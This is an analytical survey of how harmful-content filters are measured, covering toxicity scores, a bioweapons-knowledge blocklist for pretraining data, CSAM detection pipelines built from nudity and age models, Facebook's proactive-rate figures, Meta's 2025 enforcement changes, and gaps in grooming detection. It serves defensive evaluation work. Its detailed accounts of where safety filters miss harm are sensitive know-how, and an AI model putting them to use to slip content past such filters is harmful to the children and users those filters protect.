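Mendu and colleagues also ran Perspective API on the 491 expert-labelled pages. Two specialists with more than five years' experience had labelled each page independently, then discussed their disagreements. Because Perspective is designed for comments, the researchers split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. They chose a threshold of 0.4, half the default in the Coral Project's commenting software, because it worked best on separate development data.

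Even at this low threshold, Perspective's recall was 51%, with a precision of 80%. The researchers attribute the low recall to Perspective's training, which focused on hate, sexual content and bias, while their definition of toxic also includes misinformation and illegal activities. This difference is probably not the whole explanation, because Perspective's recall was only 55% on 1,680 short texts from OpenAI about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, which are closer to its own categories.

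The 51% could be too high for the web as a whole. To find enough harmful pages for the test, the researchers first had GPT-4o narrow a million pages to about 50,000 candidates, then drew the harmful pages from those. Harmful pages that GPT-4o missed had almost no chance of entering the test, and they are likely to be subtle ones that Perspective would miss too. This selection probably favours the GPT-4o prompt even more, since GPT-4o had already picked out most of the pages it was tested on.

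The study does not report Perspective's recall separately for each harm, so it does not show how many self-harm pages a toxicity score would catch. The GPT-4o prompt caught ten of the 12 self-harm pages, a recall of 83%, but with so few pages this is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

Results by harm are available for HarmFormer, a small model trained on GPT-4o's labels to filter large datasets cheaply. Its recall was 81% overall, but ranged from 88% for sexual content and self-harm to 44% for hate and violence. Many of its false alarms were news reports that described a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. GPT-4o also supplied the reference labels for this test, so the figures measure how well HarmFormer reproduces GPT-4o's judgments, including its mistakes.

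### A blocklist for dangerous biology

Some developers now filter training data for one specific hazard, most often knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They hope a language model that never learns this material will be unable to explain it, even if a user gets around the model's safety training. Classifiers that check live chatbots for weapons requests work later, after the model has been trained.

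In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million web documents for biology that could be misused. They worked with "proxy" knowledge, meaning dual-use material related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Biosecurity experts had already collected 24,453 scientific papers of this kind, and 66,360 on general biology, for WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

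They built a blocklist by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology. The final list had 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version of the pipeline, they deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, a second classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned some to the training data.

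O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on held-out proxy papers and on versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. Recall was 98.0% and precision was 58%. When they added web pages to the test, precision fell to 44% and recall rose to 98.2%.

That rise comes from how the web pages were chosen. A language model labelled about 75,000 pages, all of which the blocklist had already flagged, so recall on the added pages had to be 100%. The 1,027 harmful web pages in the test account for the entire increase from 98.0% to 98.2%. Recall on ordinary web pages is therefore unknown. A forum post that explains a technique in everyday language might contain none of the listed terms, and this test would not reveal the miss.

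The same labels can be used to estimate precision. The language model judged that about 8,500 of the 75,000 flagged web pages, or 11%, contained proxy knowledge. If those pages are typical, 11% is a better guide to the blocklist's precision on the web than 58% or 44%. The blocklist flagged 8.4% of all documents, so at 11% precision it would have caught about 3.9 million harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 31 million.

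Low precision is easier to accept here than on a platform, since a false alarm removes some training text but doesn't silence anyone. Checking recall would also take much less reviewing. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged documents and found no proxy knowledge, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 375,000 misses, and so a recall of at least 91%. For the hypothetical platform described earlier, the same result would show only that recall was at least 3.9%, because the platform's severe harm was hundreds of times rarer than proxy knowledge, which appears in about 1% of these documents.

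### Testing a filter through the trained model

A developer can also check a filter indirectly, by training one model on the filtered data and another on the original data, then comparing the two on knowledge tests. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They tested the models on two sets of WMDP biology questions, adapted to make guessing harder, on which random guessing would score about 25%.

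On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 43.0% without filtering to 35.4% with the blocklist. When the model had to complete a sentence without seeing the options, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than chance. The blocklist seems to have removed most of what these questions test, although the questions and the blocklist both came from the WMDP project and may share the same gaps. The average score on general knowledge tests dropped by only half a percentage point. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

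In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version of the model without safety training wrote the harmful examples by answering WMDP questions. The harmless examples were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions.

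On this synthetic test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the harm, was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The post does not report recall and precision separately, and an F1 of 0.94 is compatible with any recall from about 89% to 100%. The smaller model could therefore have missed anywhere from none of the harmful documents to about one in nine.

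The two classifiers ranked differently on real data than on the synthetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so Chen and colleagues used the small model and tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. The model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. This result is a good reason not to choose a filter by its score on synthetic examples.

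Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. The remaining two thirds is not the filter's miss rate, because the model may answer some questions from general science. The researchers also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched the harm they wanted to remove, but this checks the classifier's precision, not its recall.

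A broader filter may not have the same effect on a model, even if its recall is high. The 2025 paper *Safety Pretraining* describes a classifier that sorts web text into safe and unsafe, as part of a method for training safer models. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain for harmful purposes. They suggest that a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from many kinds of text, while precise technical knowledge comes from a few documents that a filter can remove.

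### Toxicity scores and technical text

A toxicity score is likely to miss almost all weapons knowledge, because a virology paper has no insults, threats or swearing to raise its score. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, since it would flag millions of mildly irritable comments before it flagged the paper. A list of swear words would miss the paper too. The blocklist for dangerous biology is just as simple, but it is made up of words specific to the hazard.

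None of these studies tested that expectation directly. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues filtered by toxicity score, and Mendu and colleagues measured Perspective's 51% recall across five kinds of harm, none of which is weapons knowledge. Researchers could easily run the test, since they can apply for access to the WMDP papers. They could score the proxy papers and the general biology papers with an open toxicity model such as Detoxify, then compare the shares flagged at several thresholds. If the shares were about equal, the score would be no better than chance at distinguishing dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

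## Using adult-content and age detectors to find child abuse imagery

An NSFW score doesn't indicate age, so some developers add a second model that estimates how old people look. Their tools flag an image if one model detects nudity or pornography and the other estimates that someone in it is under 18. Macedo Neto (2019), in *CSAM Detection based on Age Estimation From Faces*, built a tool of this kind and tested it on images held by the Brazilian Federal Police, where it detected 64% of the CSAM.

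### How the errors combine

In Macedo Neto's pipeline, a pornography classifier scores the whole image, a face detector finds the faces, and an age estimator puts each face into an age group. The pipeline flags the image only if it seems pornographic and at least one face seems to be a child's.

The pipeline identifies an abuse image only if the adult-content detector and the age detector both flag it. Suppose each detector catches 85% of abuse images and their errors are independent. The pipeline then catches 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, of them. It misses 28 in every 100, nearly twice as many as either detector alone. If finding the face is a separate step that also succeeds 85% of the time, the pipeline catches only 61%.

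The two checks' errors may not be independent. Recall would be 85% if both always missed the same images, perhaps because of poor picture quality, and 70% if they never missed the same image. Multiplying the two recalls therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate, but only if both were measured on abuse images.

Flagging an image only if it looks pornographic and appears to show a minor removes many false alarms on ordinary content. It helps much less on a site for adult pornography, where nearly every image meets the first condition. Suppose such a site holds a million legal images and 100 abuse images. If the pornography classifier flags 85% of the legal images and 85% of the abuse images, and the age estimator recognizes 85% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, moderators receive 42,500 false alarms and about 72 real cases.

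### Images that the rule does not cover

Combining adult-content and age detectors misses some abuse imagery, however accurate the two models are. François and colleagues give the examples of images that don't show the child's face and images without explicit nudity. Drawings are also a problem, because developers usually train age estimators on photographs of real faces. The law on drawings varies between countries, so an operator has to decide whether the tool should cover them.

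The rule can also flag legal images when both models are right. A family photo of a toddler at the beach may contain nudity and a child without being abusive. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) used 7,688 images from Dyżurnet, a Polish public hotline for reporting illegal content. Hotline experts had marked 2,770 as not sexually explicit, but 1,206 of those contained nudity or mild erotica. A nudity detector would send many of these to the age check.

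### The Brazilian police test

The Brazilian test set has 2,138 images, of which 836 are CSAM from real cases. The rest include adult pornography, ordinary pictures of children and adults, and 508 pictures without people. Only the police have access to the set. *A Benchmark Methodology for Child Pornography Detection* (2018) introduced it and reported an overall accuracy of 79.84% for the pipeline, the same as in the thesis.

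Macedo Neto also tested two tools the Brazilian police were using. One looks for large areas of skin colour, and the other for files investigators already know about. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | CSAM found, out of 836 | Recall | False alarms, out of 1,302 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography and age pipeline | 532 | 63.6% | 127 | 80.7% |
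| Skin-colour tool | 690 | 82.5% | 764 | 47.5% |
| Known-file tool | 495 | 59.2% | 162 | 75.3% |
| Flagging every image | 836 | 100% | 1,302 | 39.1% |

The pipeline had the highest accuracy, and Macedo Neto concluded that it outperformed both police tools. But it missed 304 abuse images, while the skin-colour tool missed 146. An examiner who will look at every flagged file on a seized drive might prefer the tool with fewer misses. However, the skin-colour tool raised 637 more false alarms than the pipeline, and its precision was not much better than that of flagging everything. It flagged 155 of the 508 pictures without people.

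The child detection step caused most of the pipeline's misses. It found only 72.3% of the images that contained children, while the pornography classifier found 95.2% of the images with nudity or sexual content. A perfect pornography classifier would have raised the pipeline's recall only to about 67%.

Multiplying those two rates predicts a recall of 68.8%, about five percentage points above the measured 63.6%. The prediction is too high because detecting children was easier in the legal images, where a child's face was visible in 401 of 402, than in the abuse images, where one was visible in only 664 of 836. Adjusting for this lowers the prediction to about 63.5%, very close to the measured recall.

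Coverage was therefore about 79% (664 of 836), which limits what better face and age models could achieve. The pipeline also missed at least 132 images in which a child's face was visible, so its recall on such images was at most 80%.

On Adience, a public collection of face photos, the age estimator distinguished children from adults with 94.1% accuracy. The police images were harder, partly because some showed no child's face. Among those that did, the child detection step found at most 84%. A vendor's accuracy on clear public portraits is therefore weak evidence of how well its age model will perform on CSAM.

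Precision would be far below 80.7% on a typical platform, because CSAM made up 39% of the test images and would be much rarer there. If one image in 10,000 were CSAM and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 1,500 flagged images would actually be CSAM. Actual precision could be higher, because the harmless test images included adult pornography and many pictures of children, which are harder to classify than a typical platform's content.

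### Other tests on police and hotline images

An older pornography filter also performed worse on child abuse content. The Brazilian news service Agência FAPESP describes the video filter, from the University of Campinas, as 97% accurate on pornography. One of the researchers said accuracy fell to 90% for content involving child abuse.

Brazilian researchers also trained detectors on real cases. Vitorino (2016), in *Detecção de pornografia infantil em imagens através de técnicas de aprendizado profundo*, used tens of thousands of police-held images and reported up to 87% accuracy in separating CSAM from adult pornography and everyday pictures. *Leveraging deep neural networks to fight child pornography* (2018) trained networks first on data that is easier to collect, then on verified material. Neither paper's results are directly comparable with Macedo Neto's, because the test images were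 different.

The Polish study tested the part of a pipeline that decides whether an image is sexually explicit. It did not test age estimation, so its results don't show how much CSAM a complete tool would catch. Gutfeter and colleagues never saw the illegal images, because they ran their models on an isolated server and received only aggregated results.

The best models were about 90% accurate when their training data included hotline images. A model trained only on adult pornography and everyday photos was 71% accurate on the hotline images. Because 64% of the test images were explicit, flagging every image would have been 64% accurate, only seven percentage points lower.

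These figures are accuracies, so recall could be anywhere from about 85% to 100% for the best models and from about 55% to 100% for the one trained on legal data, depending on how many of the errors were misses rather than false alarms. The result is also weak evidence about performance on images of boys, because only 3% of the people marked in the hotline's images were male minors.

Different definitions of explicit content may explain much of the gap between the 71% and the pornography classifier's 95.2% recall in the Brazilian test. In the Brazilian test, all nudity counted as a correct detection, while in the Polish one, nudity without sexual context counted as harmless. Gutfeter and colleagues also found that many frames from adult videos were not explicit by the hotline's definition. A buyer should therefore ask what a tool's developer counted as explicit.

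### A study with a misleading title

In *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*, Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) tested their classifier on 6,000 images from a database of adult pornography, half of them pornographic and half not. They did not test it on any child abuse material. They were building one component of a European forensic tool and mainly wanted to know how fast it ran on different computers.

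The study reports a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.78. It contains no direct evidence about how much CSAM a pornography classifier finds, though a reader who knows only the title and these figures could easily conclude that such a classifier finds 74% of it.

The 0.74 may not be recall for adult pornography either. On a balanced test set, a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.78 would give an accuracy of about 0.77, but the paper reports an accuracy of 0.74. The figures are consistent if they are averages over the two kinds of image, with the classifier recognising about 55% of one kind and 93% of the other. The paper does not report which kind it recognised better.

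### Newer ways of finding children in pictures

Developers can now use a vision-language model to check whether a picture contains a child, instead of a face detector and an age estimator. This might help with the weakest part of the Brazilian pipeline, because the model analyzes the whole scene. Researchers have tested this approach on ordinary pictures, mostly to find images of children in AI training data.

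Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Neglected Risks*, wanted to find and remove pictures of children to protect their privacy. They tested versions of the vision-language model LLaVA on 1,364 Instagram pictures that they had checked by hand. The version with the highest recall found 99.0% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 24.4% of the others.

Its instructions were to ignore cartoons and children whose faces were not visible. That was reasonable for privacy, because such children are hard to identify, but it means the 99.0% figure excludes two of the kinds of image that a nudity-and-age rule already fails to cover.

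Results were much worse on a larger collection. Among 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a public dataset, the same version found 71.7% of the 50,000 labelled as showing children and missed about 14,000. Caetano and colleagues examined the errors and found many teenagers the model had classified as adults. They also found adult women whom the dataset's annotators had labelled "girl", so some apparent misses were labelling errors and true recall was probably higher.

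The wording of the prompt greatly affected some models' results. One version of LLaVA had a recall of 86.6% when asked only whether there were children in the picture. With the longer instructions about cartoons and hidden faces, its recall fell to 14.6% and its false positive rate rose from 7.5% to 61.8%. An operator who changes a prompt should therefore repeat the whole test.

*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) provides a broader test, with 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people, including drawings of children and pictures that show only part of a child's body. The best detection rate in that paper was 75.3%, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, which used the same pictures in December 2025 to compare more than 20 methods.

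| Method | Images of children found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best method using captions only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Best method using images only (LLaVA) | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Best method using both | 93.9% | 35.0% |

Using both sources found about 100 more images of children than using LLaVA alone, but it also wrongly flagged about 2,000 more of the other pictures, or about 20 false alarms for each additional image found.

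If LLaVA's 87.9% held for abuse images and a pornography classifier still caught 95.2%, a combined tool would have a recall of about 84%, well above the 64% in the Brazilian test. But these studies tested LLaVA only on ordinary pictures, and Macedo Neto's age estimator did much worse on police images than on public ones.

*Computer vision-based CSAM screening* updates the older design with a pipeline of newer models for face detection, age estimation and adult-content detection. It calls its results preliminary and says the tool needs more validation before operational use. Commercial tools are no easier to judge. François and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it was an "open secret" that nobody could say how well child safety algorithms work.

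### Filtering children out of training data

The December 2025 study also tested child detectors as a way to filter training data for image generators. Thorn and others recommend keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, because a generator trained on both could combine them. The researchers chose to filter out the pictures of children rather than the sexual content because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

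The filter left hundreds of thousands of images of children in the training data, and it also removed many harmless pictures. It deleted about 617,000 images from the smaller dataset, CC3M, and roughly 466,000 of them (three in four) showed no child.

To see how much filtering the data hurt ordinary use, the researchers trained image generators on the filtered and unfiltered versions. They asked each generator for pictures of a woman, a mother and a playground, 50 times each, and had people rate the results.

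- **Playgrounds:** On LAION-Face, a dataset of pictures with human faces, the filtered generator was worse at producing playgrounds. The researchers think the filter had removed most of the playground pictures, since the people in playgrounds are usually children. They found no such effect on CC3M, where many pictures contain no people.
- **Mothers:** Filtered generators produced mothers who looked older.
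- **Style:** On LAION-Face, pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings and less like photographs.

A standard measure of overall image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons because it averages over many subjects. Someone relying on it alone would have missed the changes in images of playgrounds and mothers.

False alarms caused only part of the damage. With filters that raised fewer false alarms, mothers no longer looked significantly older on LAION-Face and women no longer looked more like paintings. But on CC3M, the generator now produced fewer playgrounds and more mothers who looked painted. A generator also learns about the places and people around children from pictures of them, so even a precise filter removes some of that information.

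The study concludes that current filters offer limited protection when a company keeps its model on its own servers, and none when anyone can download the model. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested whether models could produce a harmless stand-in for child sexual abuse material, a child wearing glasses, and they acknowledge that results for the real material could differ. They also tested filtering alone, and recommend studying how much it adds to a company's other safeguards.

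### The case for using proxies

Combining nudity and age models appeals to developers who can't legally hold CSAM mainly because they can build both models from legal data. AttM-CNN, a system that Gangwar and colleagues published in 2021, detects pornography and minors separately. *Data-efficient deep learning*, a thesis that presents the system, argues that dividing the task simplifies it and lets researchers build very large labelled datasets for each half. Developers still have to check that their data is legal, since the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images in a dataset that researchers had used to train nudity detectors.

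Separate parts also make failures easier to find and fix than a single overall score does. In Macedo Neto's results, the child detection step lost far more images than the pornography classifier, so a developer would know which one to replace. In the Polish study, the single network was more accurate than the methods that first detected people or body parts. Gutfeter and colleagues still recommend including those methods because their output is easier to interpret, which matters when developers can't look at the images themselves.

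A flag can include the estimated age group and the face that led to it, so an analyst can check the reason for the flag and decide which cases are most urgent. Macedo Neto notes that age estimates can also help investigators identify which groups of children are most at risk.

Developers can test each part of the pipeline on legal images before they approach an authorised partner. François and colleagues suggest asking how well age estimation works across demographic groups and whether a tool performs differently on video and still images. Tests on legal images can answer some of these questions. If an age model often mistakes teenagers for adults, for example, its developer can find and fix this without access to CSAM, then ask a hotline or police force to measure the whole pipeline's recall.

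## Testing moderation of posts and conversations

In October 2021 Facebook said that, of the hate speech it removed, its technology had found over 97% before any user reported it. Earlier that year, Facebook employees had estimated that its automated systems were removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views. Both figures could be correct, because the first covers only the hate speech Facebook removed, while the second is a share of all hate speech views on the platform.

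### Proactive rate and recall

Facebook's 97% is a proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines this as the share of items the company acted on that it found before a user reported them. The rate does not count posts that nobody found.

Suppose a platform holds 100,000 hateful posts and removes 5,000 of them.

| | Hateful posts |
|---|---|
| Removed, found first by machines | 4,850 |
| Removed after a user's report | 150 |
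| Never removed | 95,000 |

The proactive rate is 4,850 out of 5,000, or 97%. Recall is 5% for the whole moderation system and 4.85% for the machines alone. If the platform had a million hateful posts and removed the same 5,000, recall would drop to 0.5%, but the proactive rate would still be 97%.

A platform can raise its proactive rate by acting on fewer user reports. If this one acted on only 50 reports instead of 150, the rate would rise to 99% even though more hateful posts stayed up. Facebook may have done something similar. According to internal documents described in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, in about 2019 the company cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made its technology look more successful in its public statistics.

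The proactive rate is least informative for harms that users seldom report. A child may not recognise grooming, and members of a violent group are unlikely to report each other. In such cases, a platform's automated systems will find nearly everything it removes, so the rate will be close to 100% no matter how much those systems miss.

Meta acknowledges that the rate does not reflect how many violations it missed. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, also warned that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing" (Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*). The rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% when Facebook first published it, which is good evidence that Facebook had come to rely less on user reports, but not that it was catching a larger share of hate speech.

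### Facebook's internal estimates

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, made the 3% to 5% estimate public by giving internal documents to regulators and journalists. The same employees estimated that the systems removed about 0.6% of content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. By these estimates, recall was five to eight times lower for incitement than for hate speech, although incitement is more dangerous.

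CNN (2021) reports two explanations from the documents: there was too much content for human reviewers, and algorithms struggled to classify posts whose meaning depended on context. Results could be worse in some countries. CBS News reports one researcher's estimate that Facebook caught less than 1% of the hate speech posted in Afghanistan.

Fox Business describes the hate speech estimate as a share of views, while CNN describes it as a share of hate speech itself. A post that Facebook removes before anyone sees it has no views. If the employees counted only views that actually happened, their estimate would leave out such posts, and the share of posts removed could be much higher than 5%.

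Facebook objected that the estimates counted only AI removals, not other measures such as showing a suspicious post to fewer people (ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021)). Rosen explained that the company set a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts that described or condemned hate speech. The 3% to 5% is therefore recall at the removal threshold, and the same classifiers may have flagged many more hateful posts at lower confidence. An operator should ask for recall at each threshold that triggers a different action.

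Rosen preferred to judge Facebook by prevalence. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of the content people viewed, down by almost half in three quarters. But low prevalence doesn't imply high recall. If removals had prevented only 5% of the hate speech views that would otherwise have occurred, prevalence would have been just 0.053% without them.

These estimates are more than five years old and describe systems that Meta has since changed. They remain useful because companies rarely publish figures this close to recall. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasts them with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. Like the proactive rate, the 94% figure excludes hate speech that Facebook did not find.

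### The Christchurch livestream

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shooting live on Facebook. The video did not trigger Facebook's automatic detection, according to Good Morning America. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* (2019) reports that fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast and none of them reported it while it was running. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, according to Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019). By then it had about 4,000 views.

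Facebook did much better with copies, since it is much easier to search for a known video than to recognise a new one. In the first 24 hours it found about 1.5 million copies and blocked 1.2 million of them (80%) at upload, before anyone could watch them. It removed the other 300,000 or so after people had posted them. The 80% is not recall either, since nobody knows how many copies Facebook never found.

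Rosen explained that AI needs thousands of examples to learn from. He said this approach had worked very well for nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence, where examples were plentiful. The Christchurch video was graphic violence by any ordinary definition, so the system failed on a rare and extreme case within a category it was supposed to handle well. In 2021, Facebook's AI still could not consistently identify first-person shooting videos, according to documents described by Fox Business.

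Comparing the classifier with user reports would not have revealed this failure, because both missed the video during the broadcast.

### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports to find less severe violations, because it wanted to make fewer mistakes. Its systems would continue to search for illegal content and high-severity violations. In December 2024 Meta had been removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong.

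According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the US fell by half.

Raising a threshold normally reduces recall as well as false alarms. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in one quarter after the change, the fewest since 2018 (Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*). Social Media Today reports that proactive detection of bullying fell by 20% over three quarters. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09% in early 2025. Meta attributed this rise partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

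By the second quarter of 2026, that figure had reached 0.20–0.21%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which attributes the latest increase to real-world events. Comparisons over time are difficult, however, because Meta also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech (SMEX, 2025). Changes in how reviewers label samples can affect the figures too. Adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in reviewers' training and workflow.

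Meta now publishes its precision, which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision does not measure how much Meta misses. Meta has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. This figure would be low for almost any system, because most posts are harmless and stay up. If people made 200 billion posts in a quarter, that rate could still mean up to 200 million wrongful removals.

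If the policy worked as intended, recall on the most severe harms should have held steady or improved. The closest available proxy for recall is the number of reports that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent to NCMEC.

| | First quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All child exploitation reports | Over 1.7 million | Over 2.6 million |
| Shared or re-shared CSAM | Over 1.4 million | Over 2 million |
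| Inappropriate interactions with children | Over 281,000 | Over 660,000 |

The last row includes adults who ask children for sexual images or try to meet them. Reports of this kind more than doubled in nine months, which could reflect better detection, more abuse or a change in what Meta reports. If abuse had grown as fast as the reports, recall would not have changed.

The benefit for a particular harm depends on whether Meta counts it as high-severity. Engadget gives child exploitation and terrorist content as examples. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, calculated in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including violence and incitement. Anyone who relies on the policy to catch threats needs to know which kinds Meta's systems still look for without a user report.

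### Where newer systems catch more

Moderation also appears to have improved. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, newer AI systems caught over twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the people and the AI checked the same material, the people must have missed more than half of the solicitation. A test that used their decisions as reference labels would then have greatly overestimated recall.

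Meta's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered around 80 languages. They also handle slang, code words and emoji better, which could help them detect threats and exploitation that do not use obvious words. Meta says large language models helped reduce adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026.

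Solicitation and nudity are common, and Meta has many examples of both, so the results are good evidence that newer models can do better on familiar categories. They are weaker evidence about a rare threat or a new form of abuse. Meta selected these results from its own tests and did not publish recall. Meta still leaves the most complex and high-impact decisions to people.

### Why friendly grooming messages get low toxicity scores

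A toxicity classifier is designed to detect hostility, which a person grooming a child has good reason to avoid. For example, an adult might tell a 12-year-old "you're easier to talk to than people my age", which contains no insult or threat.

The child's messages could easily score higher for toxicity than the adult's. If the child writes "leave me alone, you creep", the filter may flag that message after passing everything the adult wrote. Ordinary chats between teenagers are also full of swearing and teasing, so a toxicity score might flag a larger share of harmless conversations than of grooming conversations. Selecting conversations by their score would then be worse than choosing them at random.

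A researcher with lawful access to confirmed grooming conversations could test this by scoring them alongside ordinary chats between people of similar ages. For a fair test, the researcher should count a whole conversation as flagged if any message in it passes the threshold. They should also score the adult's and the child's messages separately, and record how far the grooming had progressed at the first flag. A filter that reacts only to the adult's explicit messages or threats may detect the grooming weeks too late.

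Classifiers with a category for grooming may still miss its early stages. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) collected the category definitions of 17 safety systems and benchmarks. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety puts child grooming under sexual content, and NVIDIA's Aegis puts it under sexual activity involving a minor. The compliments, secrets and small favours of early grooming fit neither definition well. CAREBench, a child-safety benchmark, includes requests for help building rapport with a child, but it tests how a chatbot responds to the adult who asks, not whether a platform detects grooming in messages between two people.

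### Text inside images

People can also put a sexual invitation or a threat in the text of a harmless-looking picture, such as a meme or a screenshot. A text filter never receives these words, and a classifier trained on pictures may not be able to read them. ShieldGemma 2's developers explicitly excluded this problem from the model's scope.

*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that reads such text. Its first stage classifies the image and detects objects in it. The second stage extracts any written words and passes them, with the names of the objects, to a language model that does not receive the image. The company's own team tested the system on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, 683 of them unsafe.

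| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| FalconsAI, image only | 40.7% | 91.2% |
| AdamCodd's detector, image only | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| Freepik, image only | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| NudeNet, image only | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| KidsNanny, first stage only | 89.0% | 82.1% |
| LlavaGuard | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| KidsNanny, both stages | 89.3% | 83.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 93.6% | 65.0% |

ShieldGemma 2 has the highest recall, but it also wrongly flagged about nine in ten of the safe images, so its flags were nearly useless in this test. Flagging every image would have given a precision of 64.8%, because that share of the images was unsafe.

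The team also picked out 44 images that were safe or unsafe mainly because of the words in them. KidsNanny flagged all 25 of the unsafe images, ShieldGemma 2 flagged 21 and LlavaGuard flagged 14. KidsNanny also wrongly flagged eight of the 19 safe images. With so few images, KidsNanny's true recall could be as low as 89%, and LlavaGuard's could be from about 37% to 73%.

Panchal and colleagues credit the text-reading stage with this result, but their overall figures give reason to doubt that. Adding the stage raised the number of unsafe images found from 608 to 610. Unless it also cleared some unsafe images that the first stage had flagged, the first stage must already have caught at least 23 of the 25 without reading the text. They did not run the image-only systems on the 44 images, which would have settled the question.

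ShieldGemma 2's reported 40% recall on 257 images that combined pictures with text must be wrong, or must come from different settings. At that recall, it would have missed 93 of the 155 unsafe images in this group. But the group is part of the full set, where its 93.6% recall allows for only 44 misses.

An image-only classifier will probably still miss harmful words in an innocent picture. An operator can test this by placing the same harmful and harmless sentences on a set of neutral pictures. If the classifier's scores hardly change with the words, it isn't reading them.

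### What chatbot safety categories describe

Chatbot filters can miss severe harm because many of them check whether a message breaks a rule, not whether its writer is in danger. To examine how common this is, Egal and Taskin took 174 categories from their 17 taxonomies, which are lists of harms that classifiers, benchmarks or usage policies cover, and coded what each category's definition describes. Thirty definitions were missing or too vague to code.

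| What the definition describes | Categories | Share of the 144 coded |
|---|---|---|
| What the model outputs | 104 | 72% |
| What the user intends | 25 | 17% |
| The user's state, or the effect on the user | 15 | 10% |

Ten of the 15 categories about the user concern harm from the AI system, such as emotional dependence on it. One concerns self-harm, two concern the sharing of personal information, and two do not specify a source of harm. None covers harm that another person is doing to the user.

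Llama Guard's category for child sexual exploitation, for example, covers responses that contain, describe, enable, encourage or endorse the sexual abuse of children. If a child tells a chatbot that a relative is hurting them and the chatbot replies kindly, the reply does not break this rule, so the filter misses the abuse even though it is working as designed. Even KORA, a child-safety benchmark, defines its category "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability" by what a chatbot must not say about such a home.

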